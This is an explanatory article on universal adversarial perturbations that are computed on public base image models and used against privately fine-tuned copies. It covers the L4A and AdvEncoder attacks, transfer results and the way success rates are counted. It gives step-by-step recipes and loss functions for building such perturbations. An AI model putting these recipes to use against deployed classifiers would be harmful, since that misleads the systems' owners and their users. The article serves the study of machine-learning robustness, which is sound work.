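# Universal adversarial perturbations computed on a base model and used against fine-tuned models

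## Base models, fine-tuned copies and perturbations that work on many inputs

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change, usually a faint one, that makes a machine-learning model give wrong answers on most of the inputs to which an attacker adds it. The attacker computes it once and can then reuse it on new inputs with almost no further computation. In the first experiments, published in 2016, the attacker had a full copy of the model under attack. Later work studies a harder and more common case. Few organisations train a large model from scratch; most download a public one and train it a little further on their own data. An attacker can download the same public model, and so have a model similar to the private one without ever having seen the private one. The question is then how much a perturbation computed on the public model harms the private one.

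### From base model to fine-tuned model

The base model is the public model, and the fine-tuned model is a copy that someone has trained further for a particular task. For images, the base model is often an encoder, a network that turns a picture into a vector of numbers called its features. A user can adapt the encoder to a task in several ways.

The least compute-intensive way to adapt a base model is to freeze its encoder and train only a new output layer on top. A picture then produces exactly the same features in the base model and in the copy, and only the last step, from features to answer, is new. Full fine-tuning starts from the base weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and may change all of them.

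LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and adapters keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added ones. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, the user trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Adapters are small extra layers between the existing ones. With both methods, the model's features still change, because the added weights in one layer change the input to the next. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), a study of attacks on vision transformers, therefore uses the same attack on copies made by full fine-tuning and by these lighter methods.

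### Perturbations and the budget ε

An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to an input x, chosen so that the model's answer for x + δ is wrong. Its size must be limited, because an unlimited change could trivially cause an error by destroying the image's content. Most work on images limits the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any pixel value, by requiring ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. All pixel values can then change at once, each by at most ε.

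A value of ε means little without the range of the pixel values. An ε of 10 on pixel values from 0 to 255 is about 4% of the range, an ε of 0.05 on values from 0 to 1 is 5%, and an ε of 0.125 on values from −1 to 1 is a little over 6%.

The classic way to find δ is a per-input attack, which computes a new δ for each input. The fast gradient sign method, for example, computes how the model's loss (its measure of error) changes with each pixel of a picture, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

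### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, which had its conference publication in 2017, removed that last requirement. Write k(x) for the label that a classifier gives to image x. A perturbation δ is universal if it stays within the budget and if, for an image drawn at random from the natural images, k(x + δ) ≠ k(x) with at least some chosen probability t. Their algorithm builds δ from a set of sample images:

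1. Start with δ = 0.
2. Take the next sample image x. If the current δ already changes its label, move on.
3. Otherwise, run a per-input attack to find the smallest extra change r that pushes x + δ across the boundary into another label.
4. Add r to δ, then bring the sum back within the budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm this means clipping every value to between −ε and ε.
5. After each pass through the samples, measure the share whose labels have changed. Stop when it exceeds t; if it does not, make another pass.

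"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports results for six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The perturbations were computed from 10,000 sample images, with an ε of 10 on the 0–255 scale. On the 50,000 validation images, which were not used in the computation, they changed the predicted label for between 77.8% of images (on VGG-19) and 93.7% (on VGG-F). Even 500 sample images, fewer than one per class, were enough to change more than 30% of labels on GoogLeNet. Shuffling the sample images produced clearly different perturbations that also worked.

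Newer methods have replaced the original algorithm. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, used no sample images and instead searched for a pattern that increases the activations in a network's convolution layers, but their rates were lower (44% to 82% on five networks). Since 2020 the common method has been plain gradient ascent on the average loss over small batches of images. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, refined this method by also varying the model's weights slightly during the computation. They reached an average of 95.9% on five ImageNet networks, compared with 82.5% for the original algorithm.

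### Why one direction serves for many inputs

It is odd that a single pattern can do this to such different images. The usual explanation is geometric. Each image has a shortest path to the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, and that path meets the boundary at a right angle. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected these paths for many images and found that most of them lie close to a subspace with many fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. A step that crosses the boundary for one image therefore has a good chance of crossing it for others.

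"Universal adversarial perturbations" tested the idea of a shared subspace on the network CaffeNet, limiting the perturbation's total (ℓ2) length instead of its largest value. A random vector of the permitted length changed 10% of labels. A random vector of the same length drawn from the subspace's 100 main directions changed nearly 38%, on images not used to find the subspace. The algorithm's own perturbation changed 85%. So the subspace accounts for a good part of the effect, and the choice of direction within it for much of the rest.

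A year later, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) offered a theory. It proved that if the decision boundary is locally flat and the shortest paths from images to the boundary lie nearly within m dimensions, there is a direction in which a step of order √m times the distance to the boundary, taken forwards or backwards, changes most labels. Random noise needs a factor of order √d, where d is the number of pixel values. For deep networks, m is too large for this bound to explain how small real perturbations are, so the paper also considered curvature. Along certain directions shared by many images, the boundary curves towards the image, so a step in that direction crosses it sooner. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) pointed out that the argument also works with the opposite curvature, for a point on the other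 side of the boundary. The explanation does require many images to share these directions.

### A worked example

A linear classifier can illustrate both the mechanism and how fine-tuning affects it. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 100 pixel values by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. With ε = 0.05, the attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises every pixel with a negative weight by 0.05. Each pixel then contributes 0.005 less, so the score falls by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5.

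The change in score does not depend on the picture, so the same pattern takes 0.5 off every input's score. It flips every "yes" whose score was below 0.5, but it cannot flip a "no" because it only lowers scores. One fixed vector can therefore fool a two-class linear model on at most half of a balanced set of inputs, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note in their theoretical paper. This limit does not apply to networks with many classes.

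Suppose a user fine-tunes the classifier and training reverses the sign of 20 of the 100 weights. The old pattern still lowers the score by 80 × 0.005 = 0.4 on the other 80 pixels, but it raises the score by 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 on the 20 pixels whose weights reversed. The score falls by only 0.3, so inputs that score between 0.3 and 0.5 on the fine-tuned copy keep their classification. An attacker with the new weights could correct the pattern on those 20 pixels and get the full reduction of 0.5, so an attacker who has only the base model loses 0.2. Reversing a fifth of the weights therefore removes two fifths of the effect, and reversing half would remove all of it.

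The pattern is no better than noise against a classifier whose signs are unrelated to the base model's. The pushes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves up or down by about 0.05.

### What the attacker has and lacks

In the fine-tuning setting, the attacker has the base model's weights but not the fine-tuned weights. The attacker also doesn't know the task or its labels, has none of the user's training data and sends no trial queries to the target. Ban and Dong call this setting "quasi-black-box" in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) and observe that the attacker can finish computing the perturbation before the user starts fine-tuning.

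The papers differ in the data the attacker can use. Ban and Dong let the attacker use the images on which the base model was trained. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), the attacker doesn't have those images and uses surrogate data, an unrelated set of pictures, instead. The paper also covers cases where the user retrains either the output layer or the encoder itself, and where the provider has hardened the base model beforehand. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, the attacker has the same knowledge of the target but computes a separate perturbation on the base model for each image, so the attack is per-input.

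Attacks on fine-tuned copies predate this line of work. *Smart App Attack* (2022), a study of models inside Android apps, describes an earlier attack that needed the base model and an example of the image to imitate, and notes that app developers fine-tune in ways that can defeat it. Rezaei and Liu's attack, which came after that one, needed only the base model, but it targeted copies that used the base model as a feature extractor.

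The attack depends largely on the attacker knowing or guessing which base model the target comes from, and on being able to alter the input. A faint pattern spread over the whole image requires access to the pixel values, for example through an uploaded file or a tampered video feed. A visible patch confined to a small area is easier to place in front of a camera. Faint patterns are therefore hard to use against a model that takes its images only from a camera and a connection under its owner's control. An attacker who does have access to the pixel values can act quickly, because a universal perturbation computed offline can be applied to inputs in real time, as *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models* (Chen, Wang and Crandall, 2021) notes.

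### Transfer to new inputs, to unrelated models and to copies

Researchers say that a perturbation "transfers" when it works somewhere other than where they computed it. The word covers quite different things.

A perturbation is universal if it transfers to new inputs, and this is the easy part of the attack. In the 2016 experiments, the fooling rates on the sample images and the unseen validation images never differed by more than 2.4 percentage points.

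Transfer to unrelated models is weaker. The same paper tests a perturbation computed on each of its six networks against the other five. All six were trained on ImageNet, but separately and mostly with different architectures.

| Network used to compute the perturbation | Labels changed on that network | Labels changed on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
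| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Perturbations transfer best between similar architectures, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, and this remains true of newer methods. The 2025 perturbation of Zhang, Xu and colleagues changes 98% of predicted labels on VGG-16, where they computed it, and 94% on VGG-19, but only about half on AlexNet and ResNet-152. Different training data also reduces transfer, even when the architecture stays the same. When Mopuri and Garg tested the original perturbations on networks trained on pictures of places, the rates shifted by 19 to 30 percentage points.

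In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial perturbations transferred best from a base model to its fine-tuned copy, less well between two fine-tuned copies of the same base, and least well to a model trained from scratch. They trained a small network on one set of handwritten digits, fine-tuned it on another, and attacked the copy with perturbations computed on the first network by the fast gradient sign method. At an ε of 0.125 on the −1 to 1 scale, the copy's accuracy fell to 17.5%, while a network trained from scratch on the second set stayed above 80% under the same attack. When the perturbations were computed on one fine-tuned copy and used against another copy of the same base, accuracy was 70.6%. The size of these gaps may not carry over to other settings, because the networks were small and each perturbation was computed for a single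 input. The direction makes sense, though, since a fine-tuned model inherits non-robust features, which a trivial change to the input can upset, from its base, according to *ImageNet Pretraining Also Transfers Nonrobustness*.

A universal perturbation that works well on a base model can be much less effective on its fine-tuned copies. Ban and Dong found that a perturbation made with the 2016 algorithm on a ResNet-101 base model had a success rate of 88% on ImageNet, but averaged only 44% on ten copies that they had fine-tuned for other tasks. Attacks designed for fine-tuned targets do better. Their designers first consider which parts of the network fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

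### What an attack success rate counts

That 44% depends on how Ban and Dong define "attack success rate", a term with no fixed meaning. They use it for the raw error rate, the share of all test images that the model gets wrong once the perturbation is added. Other authors count only the correct predictions that become wrong. Zhang, Song and colleagues, for instance, attack only images that the target first classified correctly, though they report the accuracy that remains. The "fooling ratio" of the 2016 paper is the share of all images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct. According to *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), most current attacks on pre-trained encoders are similarly judged successful if they cause any departure from the behaviour on clean inputs.

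Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly. A perturbation makes it misclassify 400 of those 800. The other 200 images stay wrong, but 50 of them get a different wrong label. The raw error rate is 60%, the share of correct answers that flipped is 50%, and the fooling ratio, which is the share of all images whose predicted label changed, is 45%. A perturbation that did nothing would score 20%, 0% and 0%.

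An error rate under attack is hard to interpret without the model's error rate on clean images. One of the ten copies in the ResNet-101 experiment classifies pictures of textures and gets 29% of them wrong with no attack. Its error rate of 63% under the 2016-style perturbation means that about 48% of its correct answers became wrong, or somewhat more if the perturbation also corrected a few wrong ones. The perturbation had little effect on the copy that reads house numbers, whose error rate rose from under 3% to just over 8%. The number of classes also sets a practical ceiling on the error rate, since a model that gives the same answer to every input is wrong 90% of the time on ten equally common classes but only 50% of the time on two.

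Any disturbance of the same size would cause some of the damage, so a control is needed to measure how much. On CaffeNet, the random vector reached 10%, compared with the algorithm's 85%. Brightening every pixel by the full ε is a weaker control. On the ten ResNet-101 copies, it gave an average error of 13.0%, compared with 12.7% on clean images, so a shift in brightness explains almost none of the perturbation's 44%. Random noise at the same ε would be a fairer comparison because it has fine texture, as the perturbations do.

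## Image classifiers: perturbations aimed at the first layers

Ban and Dong fine-tuned three image models and measured how much each layer's weights changed, using the Frobenius norm of the difference (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The early layers changed least and the layers near the output changed most. This fits an older finding that the first layers of image networks respond to edges and textures, which occur in photographs of anything, while later layers respond to features that matter for the training task. A perturbation that disturbs the first layer of the base model should therefore also disturb the first layer of any fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning barely changes that layer.

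### How much each layer changes

The measurement has a flaw, at least for the two ResNets. The norm adds up changes over all the weights in a layer, so a layer with 100 times as many weights has a norm ten times larger even if each weight moves by the same amount. The late layers of a ResNet have far more weights than its first layer. The third model, a vision transformer, does not have this problem because its blocks are all the same size, and it showed the same trend.

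Later studies of other kinds of model also report smaller changes in the early layers than in the deep ones. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) measures how much each layer of a transformer trained on orbital trajectories changed, relative to the size of that layer's weights. The early blocks changed by less than 2% and the deep blocks by more than 10%. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the weight change in the language model OLMo2-13B roughly doubles between the early layers and the last one.

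Early layers may change less in fine-tuning partly because of how people usually train. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured how much the outputs of each layer changed in 15 language models. In 189 of 190 ordinary fine-tuning runs, the change grew towards the output. Billa then rescaled the updates so that every layer's weights moved by the same proportion at each step. The pattern persisted in 10 of 12 runs on BERT, OPT and GPT-2, but in only 2 of 8 on Pythia and CodeGen. So in some models the early layers change less mainly because ordinary training gives them smaller updates. This is not a problem for an attacker as long as users fine-tune in the ordinary way. Equalising the updates might change the early layers more and so weaken the attack, but Billa did not test attacks.

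### Raising the first layer's activations

Write f₁(x) for the activations (the output values) of the base model's first layer on image x. Ban and Dong look for the perturbation that makes these activations as large as possible on average:

maximise E‖f₁(x + δ)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squares of all the activations, and E for the average over the photographs that the attacker uses, here ImageNet. The formula contains no labels and no output layer, so the attacker does not need to know what the copy will classify. The authors call the method the Low-Level Layer Lifting Attack, or L4A. It works like this:

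1. Take a batch of 16 ImageNet photographs and add the current δ to each.
2. Pass them through the first layer and add up the squared activations.
3. Compute how this sum changes with each pixel of δ, and take a small step in the direction that raises it.
4. Bring δ back within the budget and repeat.

For this purpose, they divide each network into five parts and treat the first part as the first layer. In the vision transformer, this layer is the first of twelve blocks.

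The squares make a difference. Suppose one filter in the layer responds to a patch of the image with a value of 3 and another with 0.5, and that a small change to δ could raise either by 1. The first would add 16 − 9 = 7 to the sum and the second only 2.25 − 0.25 = 2. The computation therefore pushes hardest on filters that already respond strongly. For a single convolution layer with m filter positions, the gradient for image x is

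(2/m) Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x) wᵢ

where wᵢ is the filter at position i and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. This is a sum of the filters themselves, each weighted by its response. Once δ contains a little of a filter's pattern, that filter responds more, and the next step adds more of the same pattern. If fine-tuning has barely altered the filters, they respond to the pattern in the copy as well.

Ban and Dong illustrate the effect with a photograph of a car. After fine-tuning on car models, the network responded strongly to the tyres and lamps. With the perturbation added, activations rose across the whole picture and hid those responses. This is only one picture, but it shows how an attack with no target class can cause errors by obscuring the useful signal.

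Two years earlier, *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) had applied the loss from Fast Feature Fool to the first layer alone, to try to improve transfer between separately trained networks. Ban and Dong had a reason specific to fine-tuning, which they tested by applying the same loss to each of the five parts in turn. The earlier the part, the better the perturbation worked on fine-tuned copies. Against the base model on ImageNet, targeting the middle parts worked best.

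A second version of the attack adds the activations of the second part, with a weight λ:

maximise E‖f₁(x + δ)‖² + λ E‖f₂(x + δ)‖²

On ResNet-50, adding the deeper third, fourth and fifth parts lowered the average success rate from 72.64% to 71.48% at a weight of 10, and to 62.44% at a weight of 100.

### Noise in place of unknown images

Datasets differ in brightness and contrast, and a perturbation computed only on ImageNet may fit ImageNet too closely. The third version of the attack therefore goes back to the first-layer loss and adds images n that consist of nothing but random noise:

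maximise E‖f₁(x + δ)‖² + λ E‖f₁(n + δ)‖²

For each noise image, the program draws a mean between 0.4 and 0.6 and a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.1, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. It then fills the image with Gaussian noise that has that mean and standard deviation.

Varying the mean and spread of the noise matters more than adding noise. On ResNet-50, the average success rate was 71.16% without noise, 69.50% with noise fixed at ImageNet's mean and spread, and 77.80% with varied noise. On ResNet-101, fixed noise gave 68.39% and varied noise gave 72.20%. The vision transformer reached 95.30% with either kind of noise.

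Perhaps more surprisingly, the photographs contributed little. On ResNet-101, Ban and Dong found that the best mixture of photographs and noise beat noise alone by only about 1.5 points. Noise alone reached nearly 71%, compared with 67% for photographs alone. An attacker without the base model's training images would therefore have done almost as well using only noise.

### Results on three base models

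Two of the base models were a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101 trained with SimCLRv2, which teaches an encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture. The third was a ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, trained as a masked autoencoder (MAE) to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures. Ban and Dong fine-tuned each model on ten datasets: car models, pet breeds, food, textures, aircraft, birds, house numbers (SVHN), and the general collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10. The perturbation budget was ε = 0.05 on the 0–1 pixel scale, or 12.75 on the 0–255 scale.

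The table gives raw error rates, the paper's measure of success, averaged over the ten copies of each base model. The first column gives the rates with no attack.

| Base model | No attack | Best earlier method | L4A, first layer | L4A, two layers | L4A, first layer and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.6% | 69.28% | 71.16% | 72.64% | 77.80% |
| ResNet-101 | 12.7% | 59.34% | 66.89% | 71.90% | 72.20% |
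| ViT-B/16 | 12.3% | 77.69% | 94.00% | 94.42% | 95.30% |

The best earlier method on the two ResNets was a 2020 variant of the universal perturbation that adds momentum to the computation. On the ViT, it was a version of Fast Feature Fool. The full method, with noise, beats these by 8.5 and 12.9 points on the ResNets and by 17.6 points on the ViT. The fine-tuned copies of the ViT classified about 88% of clean images correctly, but fewer than 5% of perturbed ones. On ResNet-50, the first-layer loss alone is less than two points better than the momentum method, and most of the gain comes from the noise.

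The absolute numbers somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice. Ban and Dong tested each perturbation at four points in its computation, the last after 60,000 iterations, and reported the best result, which a real attacker cannot do without access to the target. They also chose the weight λ and the range of the noise by what worked best. The comparison with earlier methods is more reliable than the absolute numbers, provided those methods had the same choice of checkpoints. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences mean little.

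Two printed averages are also wrong. The ResNet-50 results list 66.89% for the first-layer version, but the ten entries average 71.16%, the same figure given in the paper's comparison of noise types. The ResNet-101 results list 67.10% for the two-layer version, but the entries average 71.90%. The second error affects the argument because it makes noise look five points better than a second layer on ResNet-101. The real gap is 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance with a single run.

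Some dataset labels look wrong too. The paper reports a 98.96% error rate for the ViT on STL10, which has ten equally common classes. Random guessing would give 90%, so the model would have to avoid the right answer systematically. The error rate on the 37 pet breeds is exactly 90.00%. The paper probably swapped the two columns. This does not affect the averages, but it makes the ViT results for individual datasets hard to use.

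### Copies that the perturbation barely affects

The ResNet-101 average includes two datasets on which the attack mostly failed. With the full method, the error rate was only 11.40% on SVHN and 14.60% on CIFAR-10. The models fine-tuned on these datasets misclassify between 2% and 3% of clean images, so the attack left about nine in ten of their correct answers unchanged.

Nothing obvious about the datasets explains this. CIFAR-100 images are as small as those in CIFAR-10, and the error rate on CIFAR-100 was 76.50%. The error rate was 90.05% on STL10, which has nearly the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. SVHN is not resistant in general either, since the full method reached 78.73% or 95.29% on the ResNet-50 copy, depending on which of the paper's two inconsistent column orders is right.

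The CIFAR-10 copy was not robust to other attacks. The momentum method, which uses the base model's predicted classes instead of its first layer, produced an error rate of 61.65% on it. The momentum method also did better on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, at 87.84% compared with 55.03% for a first-layer attack. When Ban and Dong put a weight of 100 on the deeper layers of ResNet-50, success on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.41% to 86.99%, although the average over all ten datasets fell. The later layers are therefore the better target for some copies, but an attacker who does not know the task cannot tell in advance which ones.

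### Does gradient alignment explain the transfer?

Ban and Dong also offer a theory of why the first-layer loss transfers. For each image, an iterative attack computes a gradient, the direction to move δ to do more harm on that image. They define gradient alignment as the average cosine similarity between the gradients for two images. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. To measure alignment, they ran each attack 256 times, recorded the gradients and averaged the similarity over all pairs.

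δ is a sum of gradients, so it lies in their span. If the gradients for different ImageNet photographs are nearly perpendicular, there is little reason to expect that span to contain the harmful directions for a photograph from another dataset. If the gradients are similar across ImageNet photographs, they are probably similar across datasets as well, and a δ computed on ImageNet will also push downstream images in a harmful direction.

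On ResNet-101 the numbers look supportive at first sight:

| Attack | Gradient alignment | Error rate on ImageNet | Average error rate on ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4A, first layer | 0.6125 | 37.44% | 66.95% |
| Fast Feature Fool, best version | 0.1221 | 38.64% | 48.55% |
| Classic universal perturbation (2016) | 0.0018 | 88.14% | 43.86% |
| Momentum method (2020) | 0.0008 | 94.62% | 59.39% |

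The contrast between the classic method and L4A shows that a test on the base model can rank attacks in the wrong order. An attacker who tried both perturbations on ImageNet would choose the classic one, which is weaker against fine-tuned models. The contrast is larger than it looks, because the 37.44% includes the base model's mistakes on clean photographs.

The evidence that alignment causes downstream success is much weaker. The momentum method has the lowest alignment of all eight attacks but the second-best result on the fine-tuned models. The correlation between alignment and downstream success is about 0.7 across the eight attacks but about −0.2 without L4A, so the positive trend depends entirely on that one attack. On ResNet-50, the momentum method again has the lowest alignment and the best result among the earlier attacks.

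The ViT results are even harder to reconcile with the theory. L4A and an earlier attack that distorts a network's internal features have similar alignments, 0.1386 and 0.1279, but their success rates on the fine-tuned models are 94.00% and 53.40%. L4A also has a 94.15% success rate on ImageNet with ViT, so a perturbation that transfers need not be weak on the base model.

The paper's appendix contains a proof of a narrower result, for a single convolution layer with random weights and random inputs, assuming its filters are perpendicular to one another. Under these conditions, updating δ between two steps never lowers the expected dot product of their gradients. This helps explain, through the feedback described above, why the first-layer loss has aligned gradients. The proof does not involve a fine-tuned model.

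The ResNet results fit a simpler explanation equally well, that L4A transfers because the first layer changes least during fine-tuning. An experiment to distinguish the two explanations would have to vary the alignment while attacking the same layer. Ban and Dong changed the layer and the loss together, so their data cannot show which change matters.

### Longer fine-tuning

On STL10, fine-tuning beyond epoch 5 made the copy more vulnerable to the perturbation, even though longer fine-tuning moves the weights further from the base model. Ban and Dong followed a copy through training and found that its accuracy under the perturbation peaked at 55.02% at epoch 5 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its clean accuracy was 95.38%. By epoch 19, when training had converged, clean accuracy had risen by 1.63 points, but accuracy under attack had fallen to 28.96%.

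It is unclear how general this result is. None of the STL10 copies in the main results has an error rate near 71% under L4A, so this test must have used a different copy or a different perturbation. The paper reports a similar trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness on the pet breeds.

In a larger study, *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) found the same rise and fall with a different kind of attack. They used seven methods to fine-tune 231 models from a vision transformer and attacked the models repeatedly during training. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, accuracy under attack rose to about 25% at around step 400, then fell to about 10%, while clean accuracy reached roughly 90% within 1,000 steps. Models fine-tuned with LoRA and adapters lost robustness a little more slowly.

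Li and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each image on the fine-tuned model itself, with a budget of only 1/255. Their result therefore measures how fragile the fine-tuned model becomes, and doesn't test whether a perturbation computed on the base model still works against it. But it suggests an explanation for the STL10 result. As fine-tuning continues, the model relies more on non-robust features. If this happens faster than its first layer drifts from the base model's, a perturbation computed on the base model will do more damage over time.

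### Other base models and later tests

The attack's success depends heavily on how the base model learned its features. Ban and Dong tested two more ResNet-50 models. On the one trained with MoCo, another contrastive method, the full attack averaged 59.74%, against 54.34% for the classic universal perturbation, and the plain first-layer version did slightly worse than the classic one. On the one trained with CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions, the full attack reached 93.61%, but Fast Feature Fool also reached 89.06%.

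*Downstream Transfer Attack*, an independent test two years later, reports a much wider spread of results for L4A. The test used three vision transformers of the same size, each fine-tuned on the same ten datasets, and a slightly smaller budget of 10/255. The success rate is again the raw error rate.

| How the base model was trained | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (reconstructs hidden parts) | 94.74% | 95.39% | 95.01% |
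| AugReg (learns labelled classes) | 34.39% | 45.63% | 47.83% |
| DINO (learns without labels by matching views of a picture) | 23.02% | 48.65% | 56.65% |

The MAE row almost exactly matches the original result, but the other two rows show that it does not extend to vision transformers in general. On the fully fine-tuned DINO copy for STL10, the error rate under attack was only 4.17%. The AugReg and DINO copies were still far from robust. The paper's own per-input attack, which selects which layers to disturb, reached 96.44% on AugReg and 88.13% on DINO.

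The likely reason is that models differ in which layers carry a disturbance through to the output. In the same study, the easiest layers to disrupt were the first three in the MAE model, the seventh to ninth in DINO and the last two in AugReg. The researchers suggest that a model trained to reconstruct pictures depends more on its shallow features. So for a perturbation to work, the layer it targets must change little during fine-tuning, and the disturbance must also reach the output. In some base models, the later layers evidently absorb it.

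The LoRA and adapter results still fit the original premise. Both methods leave the base weights unchanged, and on AugReg and DINO they made the copies more vulnerable to L4A than full fine-tuning did. The largest difference was for the DINO copy trained on house numbers, where the error rate was 5.38% with full fine-tuning and 87.40% with LoRA.

The perturbations also affect tasks other than classification, although the two groups' measurements differ widely. Ban and Dong attacked a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of a picture, built on the MAE transformer. Its score for overlap with the correct regions was nearly the same under first-layer L4A (39.38%) as under the best earlier attack (40.63%). *Downstream Transfer Attack* reports that L4A lowered the score from 48.13% to 17.45% on the same dataset and type of base model, despite the smaller budget. Differences in how the groups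 applied the perturbation to large pictures may explain some of the gap between their results.

More recent work has used L4A mainly to test defences. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) ran five attacks against encoders they had hardened, with STL10 as the task. L4A did the most damage, lowering accuracy from 82.07% to 72.10% on a SimCLR encoder and from 81.60% to 67.96% on a MoCo one. The comparison gives no figures for L4A on undefended encoders, so the drops reflect the defence more than the attack. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* extends this kind of attack with perturbations meant to push a copy towards a chosen result instead of any error.

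## Image encoders attacked without their training data

Ban and Dong's attacker could use the base model's training photographs. If a provider publishes an encoder without its training data, the attacker has only the weights and whatever unrelated pictures are available. Two studies tested universal perturbations under this condition. Zhou and colleagues attacked ordinary classifiers built on 14 kinds of encoder. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning*, attacked classifiers that learn each new class from one or a few labelled pictures. In both studies, unrelated pictures were enough for a strong attack, as long as the attack targeted the encoder's features and ignored the base model's output layer.

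### How AdvEncoder turns fixed noise into one pattern

Zhou and colleagues call their attack AdvEncoder. It does not adjust the pixels of δ directly. It trains a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image-sized pattern. A generator usually receives new random numbers each time and produces a new pattern each time. AdvEncoder draws one list of 100 numbers at the start and never changes it, so the trained generator has only one output:

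1. Feed the fixed list to the generator and clip the output to between −ε and ε. The result is δ.
2. Add δ to each picture in a batch of 256 surrogate pictures.
3. Pass the clean and the perturbed pictures through the encoder and compute the loss.
4. Adjust the generator's weights to lower the loss, leaving the encoder as it is.
5. Repeat for 20 passes through the surrogate data.

To make a patch, step 2 pastes the pattern over a small area of each picture instead of adding it to the whole.

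The loss has three terms, to which the authors give weights of 1, 5 and 1:

L = L_adv + 5 L_hfc + L_q

L_adv measures feature distance. Write vᵢ for the encoder's features of clean picture i, v′ᵢ for its features of the same picture with δ added, S for cosine similarity and τ for a constant. Then

L_adv = log [ exp(S(v′ᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(S(v′ᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over other pictures j. The term falls when the perturbed picture looks less like its own clean version to the encoder and more like other pictures. Distance from the clean version alone might not be enough, because the features could move a long way and still stay within the region of the same class.

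The loss L_hfc = −‖H(x + δ) − H(x)‖ rewards changes in high frequencies, where H is a filter that keeps only an image's fine detail, such as edges and texture. The attacker has no labels to show which changes would move an image into another class, so Zhou and colleagues aim to change texture instead, since image networks rely heavily on it.

The image-quality term, L_q = ‖(x + δ) − x‖, penalises the total size of the change. If H is a linear filter, as frequency filters usually are, H(x + δ) − H(x) equals H(δ), and the last two terms of the loss add up to −5‖H(δ)‖ + ‖δ‖. A pattern made entirely of fine detail passes through the filter unchanged and contributes −4‖δ‖, so making it larger lowers the loss. A smooth pattern, which the filter removes, contributes +‖δ‖ and is penalised. In the perturbation version, the quality term therefore mainly steers δ towards fine texture, while the clipping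 in step 1 keeps δ faint.

### Results on 14 encoders

The main encoders were all ResNet-18s from solo-learn, a public library. They were trained on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with 14 self-supervised methods, most of which need no labels. A simulated user froze each encoder and trained a linear output layer for one of four tasks: CIFAR-10, STL10, traffic signs (GTSRB) or 100 classes of ImageNet. The perturbation budget was ε = 10/255. The patch covered 3% of the image, or about 11 by 11 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, in the bottom right corner.

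The paper gives no formula for its attack success rate, but it says the attacker's goal is to change the prediction. Lei and colleagues explicitly define success this way when they test the same attack. With CIFAR-10 or ImageNet as surrogate data, the average success rate over all encoders and tasks was about 76% for the perturbation and about 91% for the patch.

The patch seems to override the rest of the picture. On the ImageNet-trained encoders, its rates are mostly close to those of a classifier that gives every input the same answer, around 90% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and STL10 and 98% to 99% on the 100 ImageNet classes.

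Zhou and colleagues repeated the tests with four surrogate datasets. The table shows their results for the perturbation, averaged over the 14 encoders and four tasks.

| Attacker's pictures | Encoders trained on CIFAR-10 | Encoders trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.0% | 76.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 70.6% |
| STL10 | 76.6% | 65.4% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 69.1% | 65.1% |

An attacker who had only traffic-sign images still changed about two thirds of predictions. The paper concludes that the attack works better when the surrogate data resemble the encoder's training data and the user's data. The results for ImageNet-trained encoders fit that conclusion, but on CIFAR-10-trained encoders, attacks made with ImageNet images did almost seven points better than attacks made with the encoders' own training images.

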